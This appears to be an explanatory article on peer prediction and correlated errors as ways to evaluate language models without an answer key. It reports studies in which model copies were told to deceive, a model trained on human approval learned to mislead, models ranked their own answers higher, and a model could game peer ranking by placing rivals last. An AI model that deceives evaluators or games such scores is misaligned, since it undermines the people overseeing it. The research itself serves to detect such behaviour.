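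With three systems, she can also work out how accurate each one is. Suppose that on balanced questions, systems A and B score 0.24 as a pair, A and C score 0.16, and B and C score 0.12. If *p* is the probability that A answers correctly, then (2*p* − 1)² = 2 × 0.24 × 0.16/0.12 = 0.64, so A is right 90% of the time, provided it does better than chance. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trace estimates of this kind back to 1979 and note that they usually assume independent errors.

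When errors aren't independent, two systems can score well even if they are often wrong. If Bob and Carol are copies that agree on every question and say yes half the time, they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as two systems that are always right.

### What the theorems guarantee

Dasgupta and Ghosh study workers who choose how much effort to make. A worker who makes no effort can only guess, while one who makes an effort is right more than half the time. If everyone else makes an effort and answers honestly, each worker does best by doing the same, as long as the payment is large enough to justify the effort. Honest effort is therefore an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium earns the workers more, provided they can't tell in advance which questions are safer to neglect.

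Everyone guessing is also an equilibrium, though it pays nothing. That equilibrium disappears if there is any chance that a worker's partner is honest and more accurate than random guessing. Alice doesn't need to know which workers are trustworthy.

One dishonest equilibrium rewards workers as much as honesty does. If all the workers find the right answer and then report the opposite, they agree just as often. Dasgupta and Ghosh consider this unnatural and risky, but systems can end up in a similar position by mistake. On questions that invite a popular misconception, two systems might each be right only 20% of the time. They would also score 0.18 against each other, because both factors in the formula are negative. If Carol is right on 95% of these questions, she scores −0.27 against either of them. The theorems rule this out by assuming that everyone who makes an effort is right more than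 half the time.

They also assume that two workers' answers are related only because both depend on the true answer. Dasgupta and Ghosh keep partners' identities secret to prevent collusion. That can stop two students from agreeing to call every odd-numbered essay good, but it doesn't help if two models learned the same mistake from their training data.

A language model doesn't collect a payment, so the incentives matter only if a developer trains it on the score or if it tries to do well on tests. For any other model, the score is just a measurement, and the theorems don't predict how honestly the model will answer.

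Questions with more than two answers need a different rule. If one grader gives an essay four stars and another gives it five, their grades differ but still support each other. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) proposes a rule that rewards any two answers that occur together more often than chance. No equilibrium under this rule scores higher than honesty, and answering without looking at the question scores strictly lower. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), the rule needs only two participants and two tasks if the evaluator knows which pairs of answers these are. Otherwise she has to learn them from many tasks.

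### Peer prediction with language models

Long written answers almost never match word for word, so counting agreements doesn't work for them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third language model, which they call the expert, to measure how much one answer reveals about another. The expert first estimates the probability of Carol's answer from the question alone, and then again after reading Bob's answer. Bob's score is

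log P(Carol's answer | Bob's answer) − log P(Carol's answer).

If reading Bob's answer triples the probability of Carol's, Bob scores ln 3, or about 1.1. Every participant takes a turn in each role. Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is again an equilibrium, and the highest-scoring one. If their beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium as long as the pool of participants and experts is large and varied enough. Neither theorem covers collusion.

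The method was tested on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, including mathematics, medicine and law. The questions had known answers, but the method didn't use them. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert, Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters generally scored higher the larger they were.

In a test of resistance to deception, some copies of a model were told to answer honestly and others to deceive. Peer prediction scores were then compared with a model's direct judgments of the answers, to see how well each separated the two groups. The judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction got better as the size gap grew, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

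Qiu and colleagues attribute this result to how much the expert relies on the answer it reads. A capable expert can often predict Carol's answer without Bob's, so a misleading answer from Bob does little to harm its prediction. Bob loses more points by deceiving a weak expert, which has to rely on him. They found the same trend with a model that was never told to deceive but had learned to mislead people through training on human approval.

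Peer prediction scores can also serve as a training reward. Qiu and colleagues trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then trained it to prefer answers with high scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Rewards from a judge model with 7 billion parameters worked less well.

Smaller experts aren't consistently better, however. When the participants were copies of Qwen2.5-7B, an expert with half a billion parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 80% of questions. An expert with 3 billion parameters did so on only 44%, and one with 7 billion on 74%. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on a small set of questions with known answers and keeping the best.

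The method is also better at detecting deception than ordinary mistakes. With the half-billion-parameter expert, the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19. With a 7-billion-parameter expert it was −0.16, so wrong answers tended to score higher. A judge of that size reached 0.24, so an evaluator who has a reasonably strong judge may do better to ask it directly. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 across fields of mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

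Deceptive models can outscore honest ones when there are enough of them. In a test with four participants and the Mistral expert, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

The method needs the expert's probabilities, which some companies don't reveal for their models. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) avoids this requirement by asking a model only whether two answers come from the same source.

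### Models that rank each other

A simpler approach is to have the models under test judge each other. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same questions and had each rank all six anonymous answers, including its own. They then combined the rankings for each question with the Kemeny-Young method, which picks the order that contradicts the fewest of the models' pairwise preferences.

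On grade-school math problems, the peer ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with Arena's ranking, compared with 0.32 for a ranking by the number of right answers. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the two methods matched Arena's ranking about equally well. These correlations are based on six models, so they aren't very precise, and a ranking can agree with Arena's voters without identifying the informed system.

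The models favored their own answers. On one set of questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave itself an average rank of 3.0 out of 6, while the other models gave it 3.9. Combining the rankings nearly removed this bias, and Haiku's final average was about 4.0 whether or not the models' rankings of their own answers were included.

But three of the six models were versions of GPT-4o and the other three were Claude models, so leaving out self-rankings wouldn't remove any preference for models from the same family. The scheme also gives a model no reason to rank honestly. Bob could improve his place by ranking his strongest rivals last. Gao and colleagues leave such strategies to future work.

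### How often models make the same mistake

All these methods work better if the models make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer in 99.9% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

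*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models using a measure of similarity that adjusts for how often accurate models agree simply because both are right. Even with this adjustment, more capable models made more similar mistakes.

Some of this agreement comes from bad questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. In at least one case, the models agreed because the test was flawed. But flawed questions can't easily explain why some pairs of models share far more errors than others on the same test.

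Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that level, when one model is wrong, any given other model is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

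Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. In other research, the correlation among human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

Shared errors limit what an evaluator gains by asking more models. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes contain about as much information as

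*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. By this measure, the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) was worth 2.2 judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer 98.4% of the time, but the vote had no way of finding out which.

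### What shared mistakes do to scores

Model judges give credit for wrong answers that match their own. Kim and colleagues used models' answers in place of an answer key and found that each judge overestimated systems less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underestimated more accurate systems, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

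Peer prediction has the same weakness. If Bob and Carol are each right on 80% of balanced yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they score

0.18 + 0.32ρ.

With a correlation of 0.56, they score 0.36, about as much as two independent systems that are right 92% of the time.

This can rank an informed system last. Suppose Carol is right 95% of the time, Bob and Dave are each right 70% of the time, and Carol's errors are unrelated to theirs. Each system's final score is the average of its scores against its two peers.

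| Correlation between Bob's and Dave's errors | Carol | Bob and Dave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.56 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

Bob and Dave can beat Carol without cooperating. They benefit from agreeing with each other, as bluffing forecasters do when they share their random draws, and above a correlation of about 0.24 this benefit is greater than what Carol gains from her knowledge.

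Alice could avoid this by scoring all three against a fourth system, Erin, whose errors are unrelated to any of theirs. Even if Erin is right only 60% of the time, Carol scores 0.09 and the other two score 0.04. A weak peer whose errors are unrelated to the others' is therefore more useful here than a strong peer that makes the same mistakes as Bob.

### Choosing peers

Choosing models from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. In Hossain and colleagues' main comparison, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones therefore raised the panel from the equivalent of 1.9 independent votes to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two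 thirds of the time, and on one of the two datasets the larger panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok.

Gorbett and colleagues studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims with probabilities *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>, this happens with probability

*e*<sub>1</sub>*e*<sub>2</sub> + ρ√(*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>)*e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)).

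The first term depends only on how accurate the models are, so reducing the correlation may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared false acceptances fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, they rose slightly. Someone who wants two models to catch each other's mistakes may therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from an unrelated one. Correlation matters more when ranking systems by peer prediction, which directly rewards systems that share errors.

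An evaluator can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking about opposites. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger, they share an error, which the evaluator can see without knowing any arithmetic. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments with 15 open models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and an evaluator could use this check to prove that at least 11% were. The check can't detect an error if both models make it consistently, for example by accepting that 61 is larger than 72 and rejecting that it is smaller.

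In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) look for suitable peers by compressing models' writing. If two models' answers compress much better in one file than separately, the models write in similar ways. They compared 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts, after correcting for length and for how often each character appeared. Models that wrote less alike also chose the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, though the correlation was modest, at about −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for writing less alike gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

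Writing style is only an indirect sign of shared errors, and measuring the errors themselves requires some known answers. Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of trusted examples to find out which judges make the same mistakes before relying on their votes.
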